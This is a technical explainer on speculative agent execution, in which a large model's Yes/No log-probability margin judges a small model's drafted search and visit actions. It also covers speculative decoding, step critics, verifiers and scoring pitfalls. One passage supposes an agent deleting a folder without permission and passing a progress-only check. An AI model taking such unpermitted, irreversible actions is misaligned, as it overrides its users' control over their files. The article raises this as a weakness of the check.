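# Using a stronger model as a critic of a weaker model's proposed actions: verification scores and where they fail

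## How a large model comes to check a small model's next step

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. Large models handle harder tasks than small ones, but they are slower and cost more to run. To combine some of the large model's ability with the small model's speed and lower cost, a system can have the small model propose the next step of a task and the large model only judge whether it is acceptable. The large model, acting as a critic, answers Yes or No, and software turns the answer into a number. If the number is high enough, the step goes ahead. If not, the large model usually writes the step itself. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the running example in this section, describes such a system for agents that research questions on the web.

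### The agent's loop

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with outside tools. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the version of this loop that web-research agents typically follow. At each turn, the model writes a thought, which is ordinary text about what it has found and what is missing, and then an action, which is a command for a tool. The tool returns an observation. All three go at the end of the context, the text the model reads before its next turn. A thought has no effect outside the context, so it produces no observation.

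A web-research agent has two main actions, search and visit. Search sends a query to a search engine and returns a list of pages with short snippets. Visit opens one of those pages with an instruction about what to extract, and usually another call to a language model then summarises the page. To find out when the architect of a certain concert hall was born, the agent might search for the hall, visit a page that names the architect, search for the architect and then answer. Harder questions need many more turns and can each take minutes or longer. When Zhong and colleagues timed the steps, the model's reasoning took more time than the tools did, which makes a smaller model attractive.

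### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias explain in *Looking back at speculative decoding* (2024). A model has to run once for every token it writes, so writing "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind" takes 12 runs.

Each run ends in a list of raw scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with a toy vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". The table below shows that example, with a last column added for the natural logarithm of each probability,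 called the log-probability.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.51 |

A log-probability is never above zero. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for programmers, gives the rule of thumb that values closer to zero mean more confidence. Each log-probability in the table is the logit minus the same constant, about 2.01, so the gap between two words is the same in logits as in log-probabilities.

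A model can answer a question with two possible answers through its next-token probabilities, without writing a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin end a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A critic's verdict can be read the same way, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

A high probability shows that the model strongly favors an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o had to judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace was enough to answer, in full, what concepts she built with Charles Babbage. The model assigned a probability of 99.59% to "True", though the article only partly answers the question.

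### One round of draft and verdict

At each step in DualSpec, the small model reads the context, reasons and proposes an action. If the action is a Search, it becomes the draft that the large model checks. If it is a Visit, the system normally uses a draft that the large model has written at the same time without reasoning, on the grounds that picking a page from a list requires knowledge more than deliberation. The large model therefore checks its own draft on many Visit steps. When the small model has reasoned at length, however, the system keeps the small model's draft because the reasoning may be useful later.

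The large model is then given the recent steps and the draft, and is asked whether the agent is making progress. The verification score is the log-probability of Yes minus that of No. If the score reaches the threshold τ, the system runs the action and adds the observation to the context. Otherwise, the system drops the draft and uses the fallback, in which the large model produces the step with full reasoning. Because the check happens before the action runs, the large model has to judge a query without seeing its results.

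Earlier agent systems checked a small model's drafted action by comparing it with the large model's own choice. They ran the draft immediately while the large model reasoned in full, and kept the observation if the large model chose the same action. This saves waiting for the tool, but the large model still writes out its reasoning at every step, and two queries with the same meaning can fail to match because their wording differs. Asking the large model for a Yes-or-No verdict avoids both problems, but the record can then include some actions that the large model approved without choosing them itself, which strict matching would not allow.

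### Why checking is cheap, and when it is easy

A large model can score existing tokens much faster than it can generate new ones. To generate one token, the hardware has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, point out that scoring several existing tokens requires only one such fetch, so scoring a short draft takes about as long as generating a single token.

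Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Thinking*, measured the difference on models of two sizes. Their model with 32 billion parameters took 0.09 seconds to write one token, or 22.5 seconds for 250 tokens, but only 0.15 seconds to read 250. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.036 seconds to write one token, or 9 seconds for a 250-token draft. On these figures, an accepted draft takes a little over 9 seconds, compared with 22.5 for the large model alone. A rejected draft takes nearly 32 seconds, which includes the draft, the check and the rewrite. The scheme therefore saves time as long as fewer than about 59% of drafts are rejected. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both models write steps of equal length and leaves out the critic's own prompt.

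Fast verdicts are useful only if they are also accurate. People usually argue that they can be, because judging a step is easier than producing one. In *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) argue that a model writing a step has to find one good sequence among a vast number, while a model judging a step only has to choose between two answers. They studied steps of written reasoning in mathematics, science and code, not agents' actions.

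Their own measurements show that even the easier task is difficult for small models. They had small models decide whether two reasoning steps were equivalent and treated a 32-billion-parameter model's decisions as the truth. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed with the large one in 56% of cases, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family agreed in 71%. When the small models gave their answer a probability of at least 90%, agreement rose to 81% and 87%, respectively. The checker in this test also only had to compare the step with a version the large model had already written, which DualSpec's critic does not have.

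When the judge has no second version of a step to compare, the difficulty of checking it depends on the type of error. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of their agent's failures on questions that need several Wikipedia passages. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures, and often involved the agent repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A judge can spot such a loop by reading the record, without knowing the right next step. Another 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The judge loses most of its advantage on these, because predicting that a search will fail requires knowing roughly what information is available.

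The check is fast because the critic answers immediately. A large model might well judge better if it reasoned for a page first, but checking the step would then take about as long as writing it.

### Speculative decoding and its guarantee

The scheme comes from a method for single tokens. Processors have long used speculative execution, in which the chip starts on work that it will probably need and discards the result if it turns out not to be needed. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) applied the idea to models that turn one text into another, using a separate drafter and a verification phase. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022; presented at a conference in 2023) introduced the form now in general use, which Chen and colleagues at DeepMind developed independently.

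The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model scores all of them in one pass. Let q be the probability that the small model gave a drafted token and p the probability that the large model gives it. (Chen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) The system accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/q).

A drafted token always passes if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the small model does. If the large model gives it less, the token passes only some of the time. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft. To draw a replacement, it subtracts the small model's probabilities q from the large model's probabilities p, sets negative values to zero, scales the rest up to sum to one, and samples from the result. If every token passes, the large model adds one more. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives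 a compact restatement of this procedure.

An example with two possible tokens shows why this works. Suppose the large model would continue a sentence about film directors with "Steven" 70% of the time and "Quentin" 30%, while the small model would choose them 90% and 10% of the time. In 100 drafts, the small model proposes "Steven" 90 times. The system accepts each of these with probability 0.7/0.9, so it keeps 70 and replaces the other 20 with "Quentin", the only token that is less likely under the small model than under the large one. The small model proposes "Quentin" the other 10 times, and the system accepts all of them. The result is 70 "Steven" and 30 "Quentin", which matches the large model's proportions.

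The general proof has the same two parts. A token is drafted and accepted with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q), and it is chosen as a replacement with probability p − min(p, q). These probabilities add up to p. The proof holds however poor the small model is, so a bad drafter only wastes time. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on translation and summarisation.

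They also describe a looser version that multiplies q by a number l between 0 and 1 before the comparison, so that more drafts pass. The output no longer matches the large model's distribution exactly, but no token's probability can exceed 1/l times what the large model gives it. They put the speed-up for one translation model at 5 times with l at 0.1, against 2.5 times under the strict rule.

A critic's verdict on a whole step guarantees neither the equality nor the bound. The probability of Yes is not the probability that the large model would have written that step, so accepting steps above a fixed threshold does not reproduce the large model's distribution. The large model may accept a step that it would almost never have written. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025) notes that SpecReason, a system in which a large model scores a small model's reasoning steps,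 does not aim for equivalence with the large model. Liu and He claim that their output matches the large model's distribution only "up to verification errors", so the closeness of the match depends on the size of those errors.

People accept this loss because the token rule rejects sound steps over their wording. Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, add that checking token by token also lets wrong steps through. That is true, but if the rule is exact, the large model working alone would make the same mistakes just as often. A critic that judges whole steps could stop some of those mistakes, but it could also let through mistakes that the large model would not have made.

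### The four outcomes of a check

A draft is good or bad, and the critic accepts or rejects it.

| | Critic accepts (Yes) | Critic rejects (No) |
|---|---|---|
| Good draft | Correct acceptance: the system saves time | False rejection: the large model redoes a sound step |
| Bad draft | False acceptance: the error enters the context | Correct rejection: the large model gets a chance to do better |

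Two rates summarise the table. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of good drafts that the critic accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of bad drafts that it rejects. Both are necessary because a critic can be right about most drafts without catching any bad ones. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are good, and a critic accepts 72 of the good ones and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones. Its correct-acceptance rate is 90% and its correct-rejection rate is 60%. It accepts 80 drafts in total, 8 of them bad, and judges 84 of the 100 correctly. A critic that always answers Yes would judge 80 correctly and reject none of the bad drafts.

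A good draft is harder to define for an agent than for a line of algebra, because a clumsy query can still lead to the right page. Some researchers compare the draft with what the large model would have done, while others check whether the whole run ended in a correct answer. A critic can do better on one measure than on the other.

The names of the rates also vary. Most papers treat a good draft as the "positive" case, so their true positive rate is the correct-acceptance rate. Papers on error detection often treat the error as the positive case, so their true positive rate is the correct-rejection rate. All figures in later sections follow the table above, whichever convention the original paper used.

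## What the critic is shown and asked

A critic's error rates depend partly on the question it is asked. A model that would reject a draft as factually wrong might accept the same draft as a useful next step. In DualSpec, the critic reads the user's question, the record of earlier steps, the drafter's reasoning if there is any, and the proposed action, then answers with one word.

### Where the draft comes from

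DualSpec normally uses the small model's draft for a search and the large model's draft, written without reasoning, for a visit. Zhong and colleagues divide the work this way because reasoning helps searches more than visits. Their agents wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as many tokens of reasoning before a search as before a visit. To test the effect on final answers, they started with an agent that ran on a large model with full reasoning, then gave one type of action at a time to a drafter that used less compute. The original agent correctly answered 63.1% of the questions in GAIA, a benchmark for research agents. The table shows its accuracy after each change.

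| Cheaper drafter | Drafts only the searches | Drafts only the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with reasoning | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Large model without reasoning | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| Small model without reasoning | 55.3% | 54.4% |

This version of GAIA has 103 questions, so the fall from 63.1% to 57.3% is a difference of six questions. A second family of models showed the same preference for each action at much lower accuracy, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

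On most visits, then, the critic is the same large model that wrote the draft. It reads no reasoning with the draft and writes none itself. If it chose the wrong page because it lacked some knowledge, it still lacks that knowledge when it judges the draft. It can still catch some errors, because checking for repetition is a different task from picking a page. For example, it might choose a page the agent has already opened, then reject that page when prompted to check for repetition.

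A search draft gives the critic more information because it includes the small model's reasoning along with the query. The critic can see why the agent proposed the search and may find a false premise that isn't apparent from the query alone.

### The wording of DualSpec's prompt

The prompt, which Zhong and colleagues print in an appendix, has the heading "trajectory audit". A trajectory is the agent's run of steps. The critic has to review the recent steps and decide whether the agent is making new progress. It should answer No in any of three cases:

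- The agent is going in circles, with similar queries or repeat visits to the same addresses.
- The agent gives a final answer that the search results do not support.
- The agent's queries are nested, vague or irrelevant to the user's goal.

The prompt ends with the question of whether the trajectory is "healthy and progressing", and allows only Yes or No.

These grounds cover some actions better than others. The critic can fault a search for being repetitive or vague. It can fault a visit to a page the agent has already opened, but none of the grounds clearly covers a new page that is a poor choice. Only a final answer has to be supported by the search results, so a mistaken belief in the middle of a run may not fall under any of the three grounds.

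The main text of the paper describes a different judgement, in which the critic assesses whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the proposed action helps make progress. That judgement concerns a single draft, whereas the printed question concerns the whole trajectory, so the answers can differ. A poor seventh draft could pass because the six steps before it were sound. If the last three steps were nearly identical searches, a draft that tries something new could fail, and the large model would spend time rewriting a step that needed no correction, though this would add no error.

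The critic isn't asked in either version whether the action is correct, permitted or reversible. Leaving out the last two matters little for an agent that only searches and reads, because such an agent changes nothing on the sites it visits, but it would matter a great deal for one that can send messages or delete files. For example, deleting a folder without permission can be coherent, useful for the task and a clear sign of progress.

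### Ratings, correctness and equivalence

Researchers have also asked critics other questions, mostly about steps of written reasoning rather than agents' actions. *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has the large model rate the usefulness of each draft step with a single digit from 0 to 9. The system accepts the step if the rating reaches a threshold such as 7. The critic needs only the problem, the steps so far and the draft step.

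In one example, the small model works on a puzzle about a woman who walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. It first says it will parse the problem step by step, which gets a rating of 6. Its next draft, an equation that mixes minutes with hours, gets a 2. A later plan to solve two equations for the walking speed and the time in the shop gets an 8. The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether a low-rated step is wrong or only adds little.

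Pan and colleagues ask about usefulness partly because reasoning models often return to an earlier mistake and correct it, typically after a word such as "Wait". This is a reasonable justification when nobody acts on the reasoning, but a weaker one for an agent, because the system runs an accepted action before the model can reconsider.

Pan and colleagues tested the ratings by comparing them with scores from Math-Shepherd, a model trained to grade individual steps of mathematical solutions. They sorted the steps into ten groups by Math-Shepherd's score and found that the average rating rose with that score, with the closest agreement on poor steps. Math-Shepherd can also be wrong, and group averages do not show how often the critic misjudges a single step. *SSR* (2025) uses the same 0-to-9 scale but describes the digit as a measure of plausibility.

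*DREAM-R* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, whether the draft step is right, on problems that combine text and images. The critic receives the full problem, all the earlier steps and the draft, and should reply "positive" only if the draft is factually correct and logically valid, and "negative" otherwise. The system divides the probability of "positive" by the sum of the probabilities of the two replies and accepts the draft if the result is above 0.7.

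Hu and colleagues object to single-digit ratings because the scores tend to cluster together or at the extremes, which makes a fixed threshold unstable. Their method changes both the scale and the wording of the question, so either change could explain an improvement over the ratings.

The critic can apply a question about correctness only to facts it can check, even though the question nominally covers every factual and logical error. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, a small model misread the position of some blue tape in a picture and built a coherent chain of reasoning on the mistake. The error doesn't show in the logic, so the critic has to read the picture correctly itself to catch it.

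The critic doesn't need to judge correctness if it can compare the step with another version. In ConfSpec, it checks whether the small model's draft means the same as the large model's own step. The large model still has to write every step, but Liu and He shorten the wait by letting the small model draft five steps ahead while the large model writes its own version of each in parallel. The small model also makes the comparison, and the large model takes over this task only when the small model gives its verdict a probability below 90%.

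This arrangement suits mathematics better than web research. A model can write five steps of algebra without outside information, but an agent's next action usually depends on what the last search returned.

*Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* gives the full prompt for such comparisons. The judge compares the main ideas, logical structure and numerical results of two steps and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It should answer "unaligned" if the match is unclear. The judge is a separate model with 7 billion parameters and is given only the two steps, without the problem they belong to.

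In Pan and colleagues' puzzle, a correct draft and a wrong one can look almost identical. With s for the speed and t for the minutes in the coffee shop, a correct equation is 9/s + t/60 = 4. A draft that writes t′ for t/60 and gives 9/s + t′ = 4 is equivalent, but one that gives 9/s + t = 4 is wrong. A judge can reject the wrong draft without solving the puzzle, as long as the large model's version is correct. If both models make the same mistake, the judge accepts it. The judge can also reject a correct draft because the large model took a different route. Liu and He acknowledge that judgements of equivalence can be brittle when the reasoning is subtle.

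The choice of question can affect accuracy considerably. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* compares ratings with equivalence judgments on grade-school mathematics problems, using the same drafter and the same large model. The large model alone solved 91.8% of the problems. With a 7-billion-parameter equivalence judge, the system accepted 63% of drafts and solved 92.8%. With ratings, it accepted 93% of drafts, even though it required a rating of 9, and solved 85.9%. The difference may not come entirely from the question, because different models gave the verdicts and only the equivalence judge saw the large model's step.

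A critic can also compare several drafts. In *SpecCoT* (2025), the small model writes several candidates for the next step, and the large model picks the most suitable one or rejects them all and writes its own. Differences between the candidates can help the large model notice a mistake, but not if every candidate contains it.

### Immediate and reasoned verdicts

An immediate verdict takes very little time. In SpecReason, the check adds only about 70 tokens to text that the large model has already processed, and Pan and colleagues say it takes about as long as generating one or two tokens. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for their large model, that is less than 0.2 seconds, while 200 tokens of reasoning before the verdict would take about 18 seconds.

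The possible benefit of the extra time is clearest in work on whole answers to mathematics problems. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" One version answers immediately, and its score is the probability of "Yes". Another writes out a check of the solution before answering. Since two written checks of the same solution can reach different conclusions, Zhang and colleagues usually have the model write 32 and average the scores, which multiplies the computation again.

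In one of their examples, a man replaces his $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs him $10, and two other services normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution under review treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it arrives at $8 after the discount instead of $16. A verifier that produces a score without writing anything gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The verifier that wrote out its checks recalculated the price of the pair and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

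Written checks can also produce an inconclusive score. In a harder problem, a solution simplified an equation incorrectly and ended with −23/2 instead of −13. The verifier without written reasoning scored it 0.827, and the one with written checks scored it 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but not by much. Zhang and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate the advantage of reasoning, so the cases do not show how often it helps.

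Reasoning before the verdict helps because the model can write down intermediate results. It can write "$16" and use it in the next line, whereas a model that answers at once has to recalculate the price, compare it with the solution and reach a verdict before it writes its first word. Some of DualSpec's grounds for rejection need this more than others. A critic can easily match two similar queries on a single reading, but it may need a chain of comparisons to decide whether several pages together support a final answer.

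DualSpec's large model reasons in full only after it rejects a draft step, when it writes the replacement. A draft that passes the immediate verdict therefore never gets the reasoning that might reveal a less obvious error. More reasoning would not help if the fact needed to judge the step were in neither the record nor the model's memory. The critic would then have to look for evidence itself.

### A search with a wrong date

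Suppose a user asks who conducted the first public concert in a certain hall. According to a page the agent has already read, construction finished in 1962 and the hall opened to the public in 1963. In its reasoning, the small model gives 1962 as the opening year and concludes that the agent should look for that year's opening concert. It drafts a search with the hall's name and the words "opening concert 1962 conductor". The table shows the immediate verdict that each question would tend to produce in this invented case.

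| Question | Input besides the record and the draft | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trajectory healthy and progressing? | None | Yes | The query is new, specific and relevant |
| How useful is the step, from 0 to 9? | None | A high rating | The search is aimed at the right event |
| Is the step factually correct and logically valid? | None | No, if the critic connects the date with the earlier page | The reasoning contradicts the page |
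| Does the step mean the same as the large model's own? | The large model's own step | No, if that step has 1963 | The dates differ |

A high rating for usefulness might be justified, because search engines tolerate small errors and the results could include the 1963 concert anyway. But the search could also return a 1962 test concert with a different conductor. If the agent then gave that conductor's name as its final answer, DualSpec's rule about unsupported answers might not stop it, because a search result would appear to support the name.

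The question about correctness works here because the page with the right date is in the record. If the small model had supplied the date from memory and no page mentioned the opening, the critic could have checked the date only against its own memory.

The comparison with the large model's step works only if the large model read the page correctly. If it made the same mistake, both steps would contain 1962 and the draft would pass. The critic could also reject a good search if the draft had the correct year but the large model proposed opening the hall's own website instead.

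A critic that reasoned before answering could write down both dates and find the contradiction. If asked about correctness, it should then answer No. Given DualSpec's prompt, it could still answer Yes, because a wrong date in the middle of a run is not one of the three grounds for rejection.

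## How log-probabilities turn a verdict into a score

A critic may answer "Yes" when it is almost certain or when it is close to evenly split between "Yes" and "No". This difference matters when a system has to balance speed against reliability, so Zhong and colleagues base the decision on the verification score, which is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No".

### From two logits to one margin

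Let z be a token's logit and S the sum of e^z over every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function gives the token the probability e^z/S, so its log-probability is z − log S. The term log S is the same for "Yes" and "No", because both probabilities come from the same run of the model, and it cancels in the subtraction:

margin = log p(Yes) − log p(No) = z(Yes) − z(No)

Suppose the critic gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72, "No" 0.08 and all other tokens together 0.20. "Yes" is nine times as likely as "No", so the margin is ln 9, or about 2.20. If only the two permitted answers count, "Yes" has a share of 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. The sigmoid function converts the margin into this two-way share:

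1/(1 + e^(−margin)) = p(Yes)/(p(Yes) + p(No))

In the example, e^(−2.20) is about 1/9, and 1/(1 + 1/9) is 0.90.

A program that takes the likelier of the two words follows the same rule with τ at zero. Raising τ to 2.20 requires "Yes" to be at least nine times as likely as "No". A negative τ accepts some drafts for which "No" is likelier than "Yes". Drawing the verdict at random from the critic's probabilities is a different rule. A program that did this and kept only Yes-or-No answers would reject the draft in the example one time in ten.

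### Equivalent scores and different ones

Hu and colleagues accept a reasoning step if "positive" has a two-way share above 0.7, which means it must be more than about 2.3 times as likely as "negative". A share of c corresponds to a margin of ln(c/(1 − c)), so their cut-off is a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Their score is therefore the same as DualSpec's on a different scale, although their critic answers a different question.

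The two-way share rises whenever the margin does, so both rank drafts in the same order, and every threshold on one has an exact counterpart on the other. However, they space the drafts differently. Shares of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but the corresponding margins are 4.60 and 6.91. This difference affects averages and plots of the scores, but not individual accept-or-reject decisions.

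The raw probability of "Yes" is a different score, because it also depends on how much probability goes to other tokens. The table compares three invented drafts.

| Draft | p(Yes) | p(No) | Other tokens | Two-way share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

A system that required a raw probability of 0.75 would accept only B. One that required a margin of 2 would accept A and C and reject B.

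The raw probability equals the two-way share multiplied by the total probability of the two answers. If that total is the same for every draft, both scores rank the drafts in the same order. If other tokens together never receive more than 1%, the order can differ only for drafts whose shares are within roughly 1% of each other. This can still matter when the threshold is very high, because shares of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 1%.

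The better score for draft C depends on which tokens received the missing half of the probability. If it went to lowercase "yes", the critic strongly favours the draft and the raw probability is too low. If it went to words such as "Unclear", the low raw probability is a useful warning.

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) uses a different denominator. Its system checks whole answers with tools such as a Python interpreter, then writes "Correct" or "Incorrect". The confidence score is the probability of the word it wrote, divided by the total probability of the five most likely tokens at that position. If the chosen word has a probability of 0.72 and the top five total 0.95, the score is about 0.76. The score applies to whichever verdict the model gave, so a program that used only the score would accept answers the model had confidently rejected.

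### Mistakes in reading the score

The formula assumes one token for each answer, but a vocabulary usually has several. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front can all be different tokens. The program has to add the probabilities of all the tokens for each answer before it takes the logarithm. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" has 0.32 and "No" has 0.08. A program that looks only at the capitalised words gets a margin of ln 5, or 1.61. Adding the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" first gives 0.72 and the correct margin of 2.20. With τ at 2, the mistake would send a good draft back to the large model.

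The margin also doesn't show when the critic was likely to write something other than "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.009 and "No" has 0.001, the margin is still 2.20, although 99% of the probability is elsewhere. This can easily happen with a reasoning model, which may put nearly all its probability on a marker that opens its reasoning. A program can guard against this by adding the two probabilities and using the fallback when the total is low. The check doesn't catch a critic that would have written "Yes, but the agent has already run this query", because that reply also begins with "Yes".

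The temperature setting divides every logit by a fixed number before the softmax, so it divides the margin by the same number. At a temperature of 2.5, the margin of 2.20 becomes 0.88 and the two-way share falls from 0.90 to 0.71. At 0.5, the margin becomes 4.39 and the share rises to 0.99. The ranking of drafts by margin and the verdict at a threshold of zero stay the same, but any other threshold can accept a different set of drafts. A developer needs to know whether the software returns log-probabilities from before or after temperature is applied.

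Some software also discards unlikely tokens before it samples. If "No" is among them, its probability becomes zero and the margin becomes infinite. A related problem arises when an interface returns only the most likely tokens and "No" isn't on the list. The exact margin is then unknown, but "No" can't be more likely than the last token listed. If "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.01 and the last token has −9, the margin is at least 8.99, so the draft can be accepted at any threshold below that.

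The same prompt can also produce slightly different logits on different runs, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding leaves a gap of 0.125 between neighbouring values from 16 to 32, so the margin between two logits in that range can only be a multiple of 0.125. Requiring a margin of at least 0.85 then has the same effect as requiring at least 0.875.

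These differences affect only drafts near the threshold. In an agent, though, one changed verdict can change the next search, its results and the rest of the run. Zhong and colleagues processed requests in batches of four and compressed their critics' weights to 4 bits for one family of models and 8 bits for the other. Compression can also shift the logits, so a developer who ran the same critic at full precision might need a different threshold.

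### From P(True) to trained verifiers

Reading a judgement from token probabilities predates these agents. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks were right. The prompt gave the question and the proposed answer, then offered "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used the probability of the first label as the score and named it P(True). Letters are convenient because each is a single token with one obvious spelling.

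Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, meaning it was a poor match for how often the answers were right. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the score separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that chooses its threshold from data may therefore lose little by leaving the examples out, since moving the threshold can correct for scores that are all too high or too low.

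Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model further trained with human feedback. Its probabilities were much too extreme, and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of tasks. For a rule based on the margin, this correction divides every score by 2.5, so dividing τ by 2.5 as well leaves every decision the same.

One result from Kadavath and colleagues favours using a large critic with a small drafter. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. But their evidence comes from whole answers, and DualSpec's critic often judges its own draft when the action is a visit.

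Zhang and colleagues later trained models for the task on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, with the right verdict as the next word to predict. The older approach adds a separate single-number output to the model and applies the sigmoid function to it. DualSpec's margin works in much the same way, but uses the difference between two logits the model already has.

The trained verifier's score is the raw probability of "Yes". Training on only two possible replies should leave little probability for other words, so the raw probability and the margin should rank solutions almost identically. Zhang and colleagues found that adding some ordinary training on correct solutions improved verification, but adding too much made it worse.

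In the tests, one model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the highest-scoring one. The verifier that answered immediately did about as well as the older kind or slightly better. Verifiers that first wrote out a check helped more. On grade-school problems, a verifier with 9 billion parameters raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On harder competition problems, which it had not been trained on, it raised the share from 28% to 44.6%.

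Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks in the training data. Zhang and colleagues gave it a solution with the correct final answer when it wrote each check, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. Without this training, Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse as a judge than the smaller trained verifiers, even though it also wrote out its checks. DualSpec's critic answers immediately and has no separate training as a verifier, so the gains from written checks don't apply to it.

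Having the critic write out its check before its verdict also changes what the score measures. Once a critic has written "the price should be $16, so this step is wrong", the next word is almost certain to be "No". The probability is then close to 0 or 1. It measures how clearly the written check leads to a verdict, and is only weak evidence that the check is right.

Zhang and colleagues average over 32 checks, which brings back intermediate scores. If 24 checks end in a near-certain Yes and 8 in a near-certain No, the average is about 0.75. On grade-school problems, averaging just two checks was better than using a single check in which the model always picks the most likely token.

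The average has to use probabilities rather than margins, because one extreme margin can outweigh all the others. Suppose three checks give margins of 5 and a fourth gives −20. The average probability of "Yes" is about 0.75, but the average margin is −1.25, so a threshold of zero would reject the draft.

### Weighing several actions

The margin can also help an agent choose between actions. Dong, Duan and Zhang, in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, published such a method in 2025. An actor, which corresponds to the drafter here, proposes several possible actions. The system predicts what would follow from each one, and a critic then judges it. The score is

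Q = log(P(GOOD)/P(BAD))

which is the margin with other words in place of Yes and No. The system multiplies the actor's probability for each action by e^(αQ), rescales the results to sum to one and draws an action from them. The number α controls how much the critic's opinion counts.

For example, suppose the actor gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The critic gives GOOD and BAD equal probability for the first action, so that action's Q is 0. For the second, it gives GOOD nine times the probability of BAD, so that action's Q is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. With α at 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and the second action's probability rises to 0.86. It rises to 0.67 with α at 0.5 and stays at 0.4 with α at 0.

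Dong and colleagues report that on complex tasks, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better with this method than GPT-4 did with other methods. They tested it on household tasks described in text, a simple grid world and online shopping. Unlike most evidence on token scores, their results concern actions, but the method differs from DualSpec in two ways that could explain some of the gain. The critic is given a prediction of what each action will lead to, and it only has to shift probability between alternatives, so adding the same amount to every Q would change nothing. In DualSpec, that would let more drafts through.

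### A scale of twenty scores

A critic limited to two answers has few ways to express a mild preference. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses a scale of 20 levels instead. The model reads two attempts at a task, analyses them in writing and scores each one. The prompt labels the levels with letters so that the software can read the log-probabilities, since a number such as 17 could take two tokens.

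An ordinary judge reports only the most likely level. Kwok and colleagues average the levels, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, one attempt has a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, while another has a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge gives both a 5. The weighted averages are 4.90 and 4.55, so the first attempt ranks higher.

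If the only levels were Yes, worth 1, and No, worth 0, and no other token had any probability, this average would equal the two-way share. The paper's formula does not divide by the total probability of the score tokens, so probability on other words would lower the result, as it does with raw p(Yes).

The full score also averages over repeated evaluations and over separate criteria. For programming tasks, the criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Repetition reduces random variation but cannot remove an error that the model makes every time.

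Kwok and colleagues measured each change on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to give a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From the coarsest scale to 20 levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

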